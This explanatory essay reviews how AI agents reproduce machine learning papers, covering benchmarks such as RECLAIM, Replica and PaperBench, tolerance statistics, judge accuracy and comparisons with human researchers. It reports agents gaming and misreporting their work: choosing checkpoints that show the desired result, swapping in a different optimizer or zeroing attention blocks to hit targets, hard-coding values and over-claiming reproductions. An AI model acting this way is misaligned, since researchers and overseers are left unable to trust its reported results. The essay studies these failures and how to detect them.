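| Claude Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 21.7% | 54.1% | 52.0% | 86.5% | $4.07 |
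| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Claude Code) | 19.3% | 53.1% | 47.6% | 89.0% | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini (Codex) | 13.4% | 43.4% | 33.0% | 82.1% | $0.22 |

GPT-5.5 raised at least one problem related to a user's report for about 90% of papers, but it identified only a quarter of the issues exactly. Related matches can be loose. For MAE-ViT-H, the user asked how to run the finished model, and the agent reported that the training settings were missing. The judge counted this as related, although the agent's report would not have answered the question.

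An agent with ten guesses may also match something by luck, because missing files and unclear instructions are common. The number of guesses doesn't fully explain the matches, since the share of papers with a match was already above 60% after two guesses and around 80% after four. A person checked 150 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 85% of them on whether there was any match.

The agents rarely invented problems, as far as Li and colleagues could tell. When a repository's authors had fixed a reported fault, agents still reported it at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers also checked 89 cases in which the agent's first guess didn't match the only issue on record, and found concrete evidence for the guess in every case. Only three of these guesses concerned a difference between the paper's procedure and the code's, while 27 concerned documentation that didn't match the repository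 and 23 concerned missing dependencies.

An inspection that costs about a dollar is worth doing before an agent uses GPU time. It helps less with errors that appear only when the program runs. GPT-5.5 was worse at predicting late crashes and wrong final numbers than setup faults. ReproRepo and SciCoQA also told the models to look for problems, and an agent asked to obtain a number may not look as carefully.

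### How to settle a missing detail

The easiest place to look for a missing detail is the paper's own appendix, followed by the work it cites. Authors who build on an older method often keep its settings, and sometimes say so. An advantage of the cited paper is that it is independent of the result being reproduced, but it may contain several configurations, and the later authors may have changed one without mentioning it.

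Related code is more precise than text because it has to contain a value for every setting. The authors' earlier repositories can show their habits, and an official implementation of the baseline can show the usual preprocessing for a dataset. But code from other people may contain their own guesses. SciCoQA includes some unofficial repositories because researchers may base experiments on code with such guesses.

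If reading doesn't settle a missing detail, the agent can run each plausible version and compare the results with a number in the paper. A published baseline is often a good number to compare against. Running the versions gives the most direct evidence because it tests the whole program, but it also takes the most compute. The results can mislead when two errors cancel out or when several settings give almost the same number.

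The agent should record each gap, the options, its choice and the reason. Someone who doubts the result can then change that one decision and rerun the experiment. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) argues that a prompt alone does not reliably make an agent preserve its progress or check whether its evidence supports the claim, and describes a separate workflow built for this purpose.

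### When a match stops being evidence

Trying candidate values becomes a problem when the number used for the comparison is also the target result. Suppose a published result is wrong, but any one plausible setting has a 10% chance of landing within the tolerance anyway. If the tries are independent, an agent that tries n settings and keeps the best match will succeed with probability

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

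If a paper is wrong but each setting an agent tries has an independent 10% chance of matching its number anyway, the chance of finding at least one match is 10% with one setting and 88% with 20. After 20 tries, a match is almost no evidence for the paper, because the agent would probably have found one even if the paper were wrong. The match still shows that some setting produces the number, which may matter if the paper claims only that the method can reach it.

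An agent should choose a missing setting using one published result and test it on another. If the learning rate is missing, for example, the agent can adjust it until the baseline matches its published result, then run the new method once with the same value. If the paper reports six datasets, the agent can tune on one and test on the other five. It should also tune the baseline and the new method equally, since extra tuning for the new method alone can create a false improvement.

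### Replica, a test of redrawing figures

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues treat these decisions as a skill that a model can learn. Their company, Inherent, built a set of tasks called Replica and used it to train an agent called Faraday.

Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. In each task, the researchers removed one results figure from the paper, and the agent had to reproduce it by running the experiment. The agent had an hour, internet access and one-seventh of an Nvidia H200 GPU. It could use code from the works the paper cited, but it could not look up the original paper or any code based on it. If the experiment was too large, the agent had to run the most faithful smaller version it could, so it had to decide what to cut as well as fill in missing details.

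Hiding the figure makes it harder for an agent to tune its experiment to the answer, though the text and caption often still reveal the expected trend. The instructions also let agents use the rest of the paper to check and improve a figure, as long as the figure came from a real experiment.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric without seeing the original figure. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then inspected the agent's code, log and figure for up to ten minutes and compared them with the original. It scored the agent from 0 to 1 on visual similarity, support for the claim, faithful implementation, use of the computing budget and scientific integrity, and the agent's overall score was the average of the five.

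Agents did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because newer experiments are harder to scale down and the models' training data contains less about them. An agent can fill many of the gaps in a famous old paper from memory, so Replica may be easier in this respect than a random selection of new papers.

### How Faraday works and how it scored

Faraday is a version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. It plans the experiment, gives coding tasks to Codex running GPT-5.5, reads the results and decides what to do next. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 242 machine learning tasks. It made eight attempts at each task, the judge scored them, and training made the choices in the better attempts more likely. The judge also estimated how much each step had contributed. When the researchers removed these estimates late in training, the scores collapsed after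 about 50 updates.

They then compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Faraday outscored both on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those. The other 68 tasks are the better test. They come from papers applying AI to sciences such as chemistry and weather forecasting, and Faraday did better on 60% of them, with an average improvement of 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex.

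The training clearly mattered, since the same 27B model with the same coding tool scored lowest of all the agents without it. Better instructions did not close the gap for Codex, which scored about the same after Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote Codex's prompt 24 times, drawing on earlier attempts and the judge's comments. The final prompt included warnings against stopping early, replacing the method with a shortcut, or picking a seed that gave the expected trend. It also included an instruction to follow the target figure if the paper's text gave a different value for a constant.

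In a smaller trial with up to eight hours and eight GPUs, Faraday scored higher than Claude on five of eight tasks, with one attempt each. Faraday also beat Codex on 19 of 20 tasks in another trial, which used altered papers. In half of the 20 tasks, the researchers had changed the paper's claim, usually to its opposite. An honestly reported experiment might contradict such a claim, so it is unclear what a high score on those tasks means.

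### Why Faraday may do better

Falck and colleagues read the attempts where Faraday had its largest leads. They judged that Faraday more often built the mechanism the experiment was meant to test, and that it covered more of the original experiment.

One figure came from a 2002 paper in which LSTMs, networks with a form of memory, learn to produce a regular rhythm. Faraday and the Codex baseline both failed at first to train the network. Faraday's coding tool began to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. The baseline used starting values and extra training goals that pushed the network toward the right rhythm, then selected a saved version that showed the desired result.

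To reproduce another figure, from Voyager, an agent that learns skills in a game and uses them on new tasks, Faraday ran a learning phase and then tested the skills. The best Claude attempt started with a ready-made library of the skills for the test, so it could not show that learned skills transfer. For GNoME, a project on predicting new materials, Faraday repeated each training size five times and reported the spread, while the best Codex attempt used one seed.

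These are extreme cases, chosen because the gaps were large. Across all 242 training tasks, Faraday scored about the same as Claude on faithful implementation and scientific integrity. Its lead came from the scope of its experiments, support for the claim and visual similarity. The average scores therefore suggest that Faraday is more thorough than Claude, but not that it follows the paper's method more faithfully.

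### The judge that both trained and scored Faraday

The same GPT-5.5 judge produced the training signal and the final scores. Faraday trained for hundreds of rounds on this judge's scores, while Claude and Codex did not, so some of its lead could come from habits that raise those scores but that a researcher would not value. Faraday never saw the rubrics, and it also did better in fields it hadn't trained on, but the same judge scored those fields too.

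A judge may also be biased toward work by its own model, as Baumgärtner and Gurevych suspected theirs was. That bias should have helped the Codex baseline, which ran on GPT-5.5 and still lost. But GPT-5.5 also wrote Faraday's code, so the bias could have helped Faraday in the comparison with Claude.

Human rankings are the only independent check, and Falck and colleagues ran two studies with current or former PhD students who did not know which agent had produced which attempt. In one, 19 people ranked attempts at ten tasks on which the GPT-5.5 judge and a simpler version of it disagreed. The correlation between their rankings and the judge's was 0.19, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between one person's rankings and another's was only a little higher, at 0.30. Where the two judges disagreed, people agreed with the one used for Faraday 63%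 of the time, which could be chance (p = 0.109). Because the tasks were chosen for disagreement, agreement on ordinary ones may be higher.

In the other study, 11 people made 41 rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by Codex. They preferred Faraday to Claude in 80% of the rankings and to Codex in 88%, and put it first in 71%, against the 33% expected by chance. But the researchers included only cases where the judge had already put Faraday ahead by at least 0.2 points. The study therefore shows that people mostly agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large lead, but not whether they would prefer Faraday on average, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge.

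A 6% lead is small enough for a bias in the judge to matter. Training fairly clearly taught a small model to direct a much larger one far better than before. It is still uncertain whether the resulting system reproduces papers better than Claude Opus 4.8, and settling that would take human rankings of randomly chosen attempts on the held-out tasks.

### Good engineering and poor research decisions

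Falck and colleagues say that existing agents are good at the engineering side of replication but struggle with its scientific side. They cite *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on open-ended research rather than replication. The agents received the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, without the papers, and wrote their own papers, which the original authors then reviewed.

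One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a tabular model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with $3,000 for model use and additional GPU credit. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. The researchers had to fix only one fault, which was in OpenClaw. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of the 11 who had answered a question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

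The agents' research decisions were much worse. They began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but rejected them after tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. In the project on tables, the agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it concluded in its paper that no such detector could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. They also broke instructions on paper length and exploration time, and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

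Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The agent spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas, so it had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a real dataset, but it made no new contribution either.

The study is early evidence, because it covered only two questions and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It also applies only indirectly to reproduction, where the published paper supplies the question, the method and the expected result, so the agent doesn't need an original idea. But the agent still has to choose a fair small version of an experiment and decide whether a failure lies in the idea or in the test. The agent in the project on tables gave up on its approaches. An agent that did the same with a published method, after one bad guess at a missing setting, would report a sound paper as irreproducible.

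## Deciding whether a result has been reproduced

Before an agent attempts to reproduce a published result, the tester sets the target number and the tolerance. Afterwards, a judge or a person compares the agent's number with the target, traces it to the run that produced it, and checks that this run was the right experiment. The last two checks are harder than the comparison, but they are needed because an agent can get a matching number from the wrong model, or copy it from the paper without running anything.

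### Fixing the target

A target needs to specify the experiment as well as the published value. For each paper in RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues recorded the experiment's configuration, the metric, the published value and the data used to measure it. These have to match, so that running the configuration could produce the value. For example, pairing a run on one dataset with an average over 19 datasets would be a mistake.

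What counts as a match depends on the kind of claim. For 62 of the 100 papers, the agent has to get close to a published value. For 21 it has to show that a method beats a baseline, and for 14 it has to reach a threshold.

When the target is a published value, the agent's result must fall within the tolerance given in the original paper, or within 5% of the value if none was given. Salunkhe and colleagues don't apply the 5% rule to comparisons, because a method can lose to its baseline and still score within 5% of it. They count any win as a reproduction, even 41% against 40%. This makes a comparison easy to pass by luck, since a method no better than its baseline would still win about half the time if the agent ran each once.

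### The tolerance for SharpZO

*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 79.42% on the EuroSAT satellite images. RECLAIM accepts a repeat whose accuracy is within 5% of that figure, here 75.45% to 83.39%.

How strict the 5% rule is depends on how the result is expressed. An accuracy of 79.42% is also an error rate of 20.58%, and 5% of that is 1.03 percentage points. An attempt that reached 78% accuracy would therefore pass if judged by accuracy but fail if judged by error rate.

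A tolerance is more useful if it excludes the results of competing methods. The best competitor in Yang and colleagues' table, ZIP, scored 74.19% on EuroSAT with the same version of CLIP. That is just below the accepted range, so an attempt that passes also beats the competitors' published scores. This was not true of LayerNorm Scaling, where the baseline came within 5% of the target.

### Sampling error and random seeds

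RECLAIM counts every value as a hit or a miss, but a value near the edge of the range could land on either side by chance. Part of the chance comes from the test images. If a model has accuracy p on a random sample of n images, the standard error of that accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

Researchers split EuroSAT in different ways. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025) lists 8,100 test images, while *Towards Fine-Grained Adaptation of CLIP via a Self-Trained Alignment Score* (2025) lists 5,000. Yang and colleagues appear to use the same collection of 11 datasets as the first paper, so their test set is more likely to have 8,100 images. That size gives a standard error of 0.45 points, compared with 0.57 points for 5,000 images.

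The random seed adds more variation. SharpZO starts from random values and improves the prompt by making random changes to it, so two correct runs will give different accuracies. Yang and colleagues found that SharpZO varied less during training than two competing methods, but their results table gives only one number per dataset, without a spread. The calculation below therefore assumes a standard deviation of one point between seeds. Combining the two sources gives

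√(0.45² + 1²) ≈ 1.10 points,

and a 95% margin of 1.96 × 1.10 ≈ 2.15 points on each side of the measured value. An attempt is a clear success if this whole interval lies inside the accepted range and a clear failure if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the result is undecided. Averaging five seeds reduces the margin to 1.24 points.

| | Success | Undecided | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECLAIM's rule | 75.45% to 83.39% | – | Any other value |
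| One run, with its margin | 77.6% to 81.2% | 73.3% to 77.6%, or 81.2% to 85.5% | Below 73.3% or above 85.5% |
| Average of five seeds, with its margin | 76.7% to 82.1% | 74.2% to 76.7%, or 82.1% to 84.6% | Below 74.2% or above 84.6% |

If the agent tests on exactly the same images as the paper, both results have the same sampling error, which cancels out when they are compared. This only narrows the margin for one run from 2.15 to 1.96 points, because most of the margin comes from variation between seeds. The margin therefore depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation across seeds. If that were two points or more, no single run could be a clear success.

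Salunkhe and colleagues estimate that each SharpZO run takes 0.07 H100-hours, so repeating it with five seeds would cost about 70 cents in GPU time. Even if the estimate is several times too low, there is little reason to leave the result undecided.

Other experiments need different margins. When Muse Spark 1.2 trained TAMI with five seeds, the results ranged only from 98.88% to 98.92%, so one seed would have been enough. MiniMax-M2.7's attempt at SemCoT got 39% against a target of about 46%, which RECLAIM counts as a miss. But the agent tested only 200 problems, which gives a 95% interval from about 32% to 46% before adding any variation between seeds. That interval overlaps the accepted range, which starts at 43.7%. Unless the published result came from the same 200 problems, this attempt is better described as undecided.

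RECLAIM gives an otherwise perfect attempt a 10 if the agent fixed the seed or averaged several runs, and a 9 if it relied on a single run without a fixed seed. Both grades count as reproductions.

### Checking that it was the right experiment

SharpZO scores 80.77% on EuroSAT with a version of CLIP built on the ResNet-50 image network. The target uses the ViT-B/16 version, but 80.77% is well inside the accepted range. An agent that loaded the wrong version would therefore pass if the judge looked only at the score, so the judge also has to check the command and the settings.

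Settings can also change a result much more than chance does. The ZIP paper reported 64.60% on EuroSAT with a limit on how many times the method could query the model. Yang and colleagues ran ZIP without that limit and got 74.19%. An agent that overlooked such a limit could miss a target by almost ten points and wrongly blame the paper.

A result much better than the target can also mean that the agent ran the wrong experiment. One RECLAIM paper without code describes a way of training a compressed image classifier, and the target accuracy was 79.01%. Muse Spark 1.2 implemented the paper's update rule, but the classifier's accuracy was still below 12% after two passes through the data. A standard optimizer reached 83% in the same test, so the agent used that instead, finished with 89.26% and reported success. The judge gave the attempt zero because the agent had used the kind of method that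 the paper argues against.

### When a smaller experiment is enough

Most researchers can't afford to repeat a paper's largest experiment. Salunkhe and colleagues therefore chose small experiments as targets, but the agent has to run them in full. It may not switch to a smaller model, because the published number was measured with the original one. It also may not test on only part of the data. With 500 EuroSAT images instead of 8,100, sampling alone would give a margin of error of 3.5 points, almost as wide as the tolerance.

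Even a full run of a small experiment covers only part of what a paper claims. Matching 79.42% supports the claim that SharpZO reaches this accuracy on satellite images, which are only one of 11 datasets. It doesn't directly test whether SharpZO is better than other methods, since the agent doesn't have to run them. Yang and colleagues write that SharpZO beats ZIP on all 11 datasets with this version of CLIP, but their table supports this only for their own rerun of ZIP. On pictures of flowers, the original ZIP paper reported 92.30%, compared with 88.02% for SharpZO.

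Sometimes a paper includes no experiment small enough for the agent to run, so the agent has to design one, as in the Replica tasks. The agent then has no published number to match and can only test for a pattern, such as whether the new method still beats the baseline. Finding that pattern supports the paper's claim if the agent scales down the method and the baseline equally and the claim doesn't depend on scale. If the paper is about very large models or very long training, a small version tests something else. For example, a method that prevents failures that occur only in very deep networks may show no benefit in a shallow one, which would be little evidence against the paper.

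Scaling down one side of a comparison more than the other can produce a false success or a false failure. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attempt at the mixture-of-experts paper, the judge marked the comparison as flawed partly because the baseline had stopped after only 205 training steps. The judge also objected that the agent had compared losses on the training data when the target was a score on validation data.

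### Tracing the number to a run

RECLAIM's judge, Claude Sonnet 5, starts from the number in the agent's report and looks for the command that produced it. It checks that the command finished, ran for a plausible time and left output files of a plausible size. It can also write a short script to recompute the score from saved predictions. It did this for Toto, a forecasting model, and got the same value Muse Spark 1.2 had reported.

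The judge never repeats the experiment, and the agent can edit the folder that holds the logs without RECLAIM detecting the change. PaperBench and PaperBenchX avoid this problem by running the agent's program again on a clean machine, but doing that for long training runs would roughly double the GPU cost.

The judge raises a flag for each problem it finds with a number, so an attempt can have several flags. The table shows the flags that fall into named groups. The other 421 of the 641 flags fit none of these groups.

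| Problem | What the agent does | How to catch it | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data or scale | Uses an easier part of the data, a smaller sample or a different model size | Compare the command and settings with the target | 134 |
| Invented or self-scored value | Makes up a result, or scores its predictions against its own answers | Check which answers the scoring program used and count the predictions | 35 |
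| Easier metric | Reports a related measure that is easier to satisfy | Read the scoring program | 28 |
| Old results file | Takes the number from a file that came with the code | Compare the file's date with the time of the run | 17 |
| Number from the paper | Repeats the published value | Look for a calculation behind the matching digits | 5 |
| Hard-coded value | Writes the result into the program as a constant | Search the code for the number | 1 |

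Most flags were for minor problems. But 53 attempts had at least one serious flag, which automatically reduced the grade to zero.

An agent may use the authors' released weights, data and settings, but it has to compute the result itself. If it averages the scores in a released results file, it will get the published number even if that number is wrong. An agent that does this gets at most 4 out of 10 if it admits it, and zero if it presents the number as its own measurement.

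A proxy value is one that the agent measures on an easier substitute and reports as the target. Proxy values are harder to catch by tracing because the agent really did measure them. One paper replaces some of the attention blocks in the language model Mistral-7B with a simpler calculation, and the target was a 1.20-fold increase in speed. MiniMax-M2.7 first implemented this method faithfully, but its version was too slow. The agent then made the attention blocks return zeros, which skipped the calculation altogether, and reported the resulting speed. That speed matched the logs, but it was not the speed of the paper's method.

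### Invented results in AI-written papers

Evidence from AI-written research suggests that hard-coded values are more common than the single flag in RECLAIM implies. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had a coding agent check 6,978 results and figures from 144 papers written mainly or entirely by AI. The agent first compared each claim with the code and saved logs, then ran the code if that did not settle the matter. It judged 21.2% of the claims to be fabricated. The researchers count any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output as fabrication, so the figure includes honest programming mistakes.

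In most of these cases, the code did not carry out the experiment that the paper described, and 45% of such cases involved simulated or hard-coded values. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5%, but the program had set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. A plausible spread between runs therefore doesn't prove that any runs took place.

Many false results are easy to find by checking the files. In 86% of cases where the experiment matched its description but the reported value was wrong, the value contradicted logs or results already saved with the code. AI reviewers, who mostly read only the paper, missed over 85% of the fabrications that the coding agent found.

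People checked the flagged claims in 30 papers and agreed with 142 of the 144 that Claude Code had flagged (98.6%). They did not search for fabrications it had missed. But when Chen and colleagues used Codex on the same papers, people confirmed 270 of its 337 flags, so Claude Code seems to have missed more than a hundred fabrications. A flag from Claude Code is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but if it doesn't flag a result, that is only weak evidence that the result is genuine.

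The fabrication rate also depends heavily on the system. Only 0.4% of the claims from FARS, a research system released in 2026, were fabricated. These papers report new research, with no published number to copy or match, so none of the rates apply directly to reproduction.

### How accurate the judges are

Researchers test a judge by comparing its decisions with those of people. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed. Recall is the share of people's passes that the judge passed too. F1 combines the two:

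F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A judge's F1 score is 1 when the judge and the human graders pass exactly the same items, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. PaperBench's judge has an F1 of 0.83 and RECLAIM's has 0.82. These two figures measure different things, although Salunkhe and colleagues mention them together.

Starace and colleagues tested their judge on individual requirements, such as whether the code contains a certain training step. They report an average F1 score, on which random grading gets 0.49. The judge used OpenAI's o3-mini and cost about $66 for each attempt it graded. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.73 and cost $120.

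RECLAIM's F1 of 0.82 measures how well its judge agreed with human graders on whether a whole attempt passed. Three people graded the 396 attempts that had started, one person per attempt, without seeing the judge's grades. The judge had passed 73. If the people had also passed 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both passed about 60 of the same attempts and each passed about 13 that the other didn't. The same F1 is possible if the people passed anywhere from about 51 to 105 attempts, so it doesn't show whether RECLAIM's overall success rate of 18% is too high or too low.

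A judge that passed attempts at random would also get a much lower F1 in RECLAIM than in PaperBench. If people passed 18% of the attempts and a judge passed 18% at random, F1 would be about 0.18. This doesn't show that RECLAIM's judge is better than PaperBench's, because one kind of decision may be harder than the other.

A single grading mistake can also matter more in RECLAIM than in PaperBench. A PaperBench rubric usually has hundreds of requirements, so one wrong decision barely changes the score. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but consistent leniency doesn't. In RECLAIM, grading a paper 8 instead of 7 changes its result from failed to reproduced.

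Human decisions are also an imperfect standard. Only one person graded each RECLAIM attempt, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have agreed. The graders also relied on the same files as the judge, so an altered log could have misled both.

### What agents report about their own work

At the end of each RECLAIM attempt, the agent stated whether it had reproduced the result. It claimed success in 128 attempts, but the judge confirmed only 73 reproductions across all attempts, including some where the agent had not claimed success.

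MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and the judge found 10, so more than three-quarters of its claims were wrong by the judge's standard. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the judge found 27, so it failed to claim at least eight successes. Comparing these totals for each agent shows that at most 65 of the 128 claims could have been correct.

Discounting every claim by the same amount would not correct the agents' reports, because one agent claimed far too much and another too little. Checking only the claimed successes would also miss some real ones that the agents did not claim. Ranking the four agents by their own reports would have put MiniMax-M2.7 above DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the most confirmed reproductions.

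### What the model may have seen in training

A model's training data may include a paper's code or results, a problem known as contamination. If the agent only reports a memorized number, tracing will show that no run produced it. If the agent reproduces memorized code and runs it, the result is a real measurement, but it is closer to a rerun than to an independent reimplementation and overstates the agent's ability to work from a description.

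Testers can try to avoid contamination by using newer papers. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that they could rebuild it each year from the latest conferences. This prevents contamination only if the papers and their code came out after the model's training cutoff, but all four models in the first round were newer than the papers. A new set of papers also loses this protection as developers train new models.

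PaperBench's list of forbidden websites doesn't prevent a model from reproducing code from its training data. Searching the logs for those websites also misses copies of the code on sites that the testers didn't list.

Using papers without released code reduces the risk further, because there is no official code to remember. The model may still have seen someone else's implementation or the code for a closely related method, and the authors may release code later. Agents do worse on these papers, but that doesn't show how much memory helps on other papers, because implementing a method from its description is harder even for an agent that remembers nothing.

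RECLAIM's ARM machines also offer some protection, because the installation steps an agent remembers often fail on them. The agent can still remember the method itself, including settings that the paper leaves out.

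## Agents and people compared on success, time and cost

People also fail to reproduce many machine learning papers, so an agent's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the human rate. The largest count comes from the researcher Edward Raff, who spent years programming published algorithms from scratch without looking at the authors' code. He reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or about 64%, according to Salunkhe and colleagues.

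Raff's success depended heavily on help from the papers' authors. Raff sent authors questions about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that some necessary details are missing from the papers. RECLAIM's agents get no help from authors, while PaperBench gives agents some in advance, in the addendum.

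Gundersen and colleagues suspect Raff's rate is higher than the rate for the whole field. Raff chose papers that suited one software library, mostly on statistical methods, and experience with one method probably helped with the next. Gundersen and colleagues started with 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight that needed inaccessible data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting the authors.

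| Outcome | Code and data released (7 papers) | Only data released (15 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproduced | 5 | 1 |
| Partly reproduced | 1 | 4 |
| Not reproduced | 1 | 5 |
| No result | 0 | 5 |
| Average hours recorded | 25 | 35 |

Including partial successes, the rates are 86% and 33%, but the sample is so small that a gap this wide would appear by chance about 6% of the time if code made no difference.

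The standard for success was also lenient. Some papers contained dozens of experiments, and the team finished every experiment in only three papers. One paper counted as a success although the team had finished only one of its ten experiments. Other researchers who ran released code have reported much lower rates. In three studies that Gundersen and colleagues cite, people repeated only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they selected.

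Raff's 64% and the 15% that RECLAIM's best agent achieved on papers without code measure different things. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if about three-quarters of its claims held up, whereas a RECLAIM agent usually has to get within 5% of one number. Raff had no fixed deadline, while a RECLAIM agent has at most 300 rounds. Raff's papers were also older. These differences mostly favor Raff, but RECLAIM's agents had the advantage of reproducing only one small experiment per paper. Nobody knows how large each effect is, so neither rate can be sensibly adjusted to match the other. A fair comparison needs people and agents to work on the same papers.

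### Machine learning PhDs and o1 on PaperBench

Starace and colleagues compared agents with people in early 2025. They recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, at universities including Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. Candidates had to pass a technical test. They used four of PaperBench's 20 papers, with three separate attempts at each, and matched participants with the papers they felt most confident about.

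Participants worked part-time over four weeks under much the same rules as the agents. They could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the trial compared an agent working alone with people who may have had help from AI. After a week, the testers graded all three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one.

The agent was OpenAI's o1 in IterativeAgent, the scaffold that does not let a model stop early. It ran for 36 hours, and the testers graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. They also graded snapshots of the participants' work, using timesheets to count the hours.

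o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The participants' scores rose slowly in the early hours and passed o1's after 24 hours. At 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three of the papers, and o1 scored 26.6% on the same three. The comparison leaves out the fourth paper, on adapting a model to new data using only forward passes, because the human attempt at it ended after 24 hours.

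o1 probably led early because it wrote a large amount of code immediately, while the participants seem to have spent their first hours reading the paper. Written code accounts for about half of PaperBench's total weight, so this raised o1's score quickly. Improving the score after that requires running the experiments, noticing what is wrong and deciding what to fix next, and o1 did little of this in its remaining 35 hours. By weight, the best human attempts met 20.4% of the requirements for executed code, while o1 met 7.4% in its 36-hour runs on all 20 papers.

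Starace and colleagues point out that in RE-Bench, an earlier test of research engineering, agents also outperformed people over short periods and fell behind them over longer ones.

The final gap of about 15 points somewhat overstates the participants' advantage, because it compares the best of three human attempts with o1's average over three runs. In o1's 12-hour runs on the full benchmark, the best of three runs on a paper scored about 5 points more than the average. Comparing best with best might remove about a third of the gap. A participant's 48 recorded hours could also include much less than 48 hours of work, because the whole night counted if they left an experiment running overnight.

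The trial used a version of o1 from December 2024, and several generations of stronger models have come out since. The crossover at 24 hours applies to the agents of early 2025. People might overtake a current agent later or not at all.

### A randomized trial of working with an agent

In 2026, Nadgir and colleagues asked how much time an agent saves a person who already has a paper's original code. They chose 20 papers with public code in Python or R. Ten were machine learning papers that had won awards at major conferences, including one on Informer, a method for forecasting long time series. The other ten were social science papers that the Institute for Replication had already examined, including one on the French yellow vest protests and attitudes to a carbon tax. For each paper, the target was one published result that the team expected to need less than 45 minutes of computing.

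Five of the study's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, each tried to reproduce ten papers, five with an agent and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. Two or three people attempted each paper, with at least one using an agent and at least one working without. Within these limits, the researchers assigned papers and conditions at random, and nobody attempted a paper they had seen while the team was choosing papers for the study.

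In the sessions with an agent, GPT-5.4 ran in Codex CLI at its highest reasoning setting and could execute commands without asking permission. Its instructions allowed it to fix paths and library versions but not to change the code's scientific logic. If it failed two or three times on the same error, it had to stop and ask the person for help. In the manual sessions, people could search the web but could not use generative AI, and they had to turn off the AI summaries in Google's results. Every session had a three-hour limit.

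#### Time saved

Some papers are harder than others and some people work faster, so the researchers estimated the effect of the agent with a model that accounts for both:

log(duration) = constant + effect of working manually + effect of the paper + effect of the person + error

Manual sessions took an estimated 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent (the model's coefficient was 0.7485 on a log scale, and e^0.7485 ≈ 2.11). The standard error of 0.092 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 2.8, so the agent almost certainly saved time on these papers, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

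The true ratio is probably higher than 2.11. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit without a result, and the model treats them as if they had finished then. None of the sessions with an agent reached the limit.

The ratio also compares session length, not the amount of human work. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent needed no help after the person started the machine and entered the prompt. The person could have spent much of that time on something else, so using an agent may save considerably more human attention than time.

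#### Results and blockers

The researchers also recorded whether each session matched the published result. If the first run did not match, the person or agent ran the code twice more and checked whether the published value fell within the prediction interval for the three runs.

| Outcome | With the agent | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 | 11 |
| Within the prediction interval | 3 | 4 |
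| Failed only because time ran out | 0 | 5 |
| Other failure | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 25 |

People matched the published result in 72% of the sessions with an agent and 60% of the manual ones, a difference of three sessions that could easily be chance. Among the manual sessions that finished in time, 15 of 20 (75%) succeeded, about the same rate as with the agent. The sessions that ran out of time may have involved harder papers, so the 75% could overstate how well people do without an agent. Still, the agent seems to have helped mainly by getting people to a result sooner.

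After each session with an agent, the person marked the tasks where it had been useful. Setting up the environment was marked in all 25 sessions, running the code in 23, finding the main scripts in 20, working through the README and related files in 19, and interpreting intermediate results in only six. For a paper on testing language models, the agent had to rebuild an old set of Python libraries before the released test files would load.

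A review of the logs, assisted by GPT-5.4 in Codex, found 122 obstacles in the 25 sessions with an agent. Of these, 74 came up during setup and only eight while extracting or reporting the result. The agent fully or partly overcame 112 of 114 obstacles on the papers it completed alone, while people working manually left 11 of 60 unresolved. Agents ran into more obstacles partly because they worked on a machine without a screen and sometimes mistook a slow installation for a frozen one. The same model did the work and helped review it, so these counts are less reliable than the session times.

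People stepped in during the other six sessions, usually over a decision about the experiment. One agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until the person told it to check the paper. Another used the hyperparameters in the repository when the task was to reproduce the paper's result. A third stopped to ask because it had worked out that training 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days, and the person agreed to use the authors' trained models instead.

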